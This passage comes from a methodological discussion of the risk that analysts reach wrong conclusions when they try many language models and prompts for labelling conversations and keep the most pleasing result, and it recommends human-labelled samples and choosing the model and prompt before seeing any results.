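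These figures show what is possible, not how often researchers are wrong in practice. Someone who chose one model and one prompt in advance would reach a wrong conclusion less often. The risk is greater for an analyst who tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose results look most sensible, even if the analyst doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

Checking that a second model or prompt gives the same answer helps only a little. In 58.4% of cases, at least two top models could lead to a wrong conclusion, and in 56.7% a single top model could do so with at least two prompts. A human-labelled sample is a better safeguard because a company can use it to measure the errors directly. If nobody is allowed to read the conversations, the company can at least choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, then publish how many other combinations it tried and how many of them showed the same difference.
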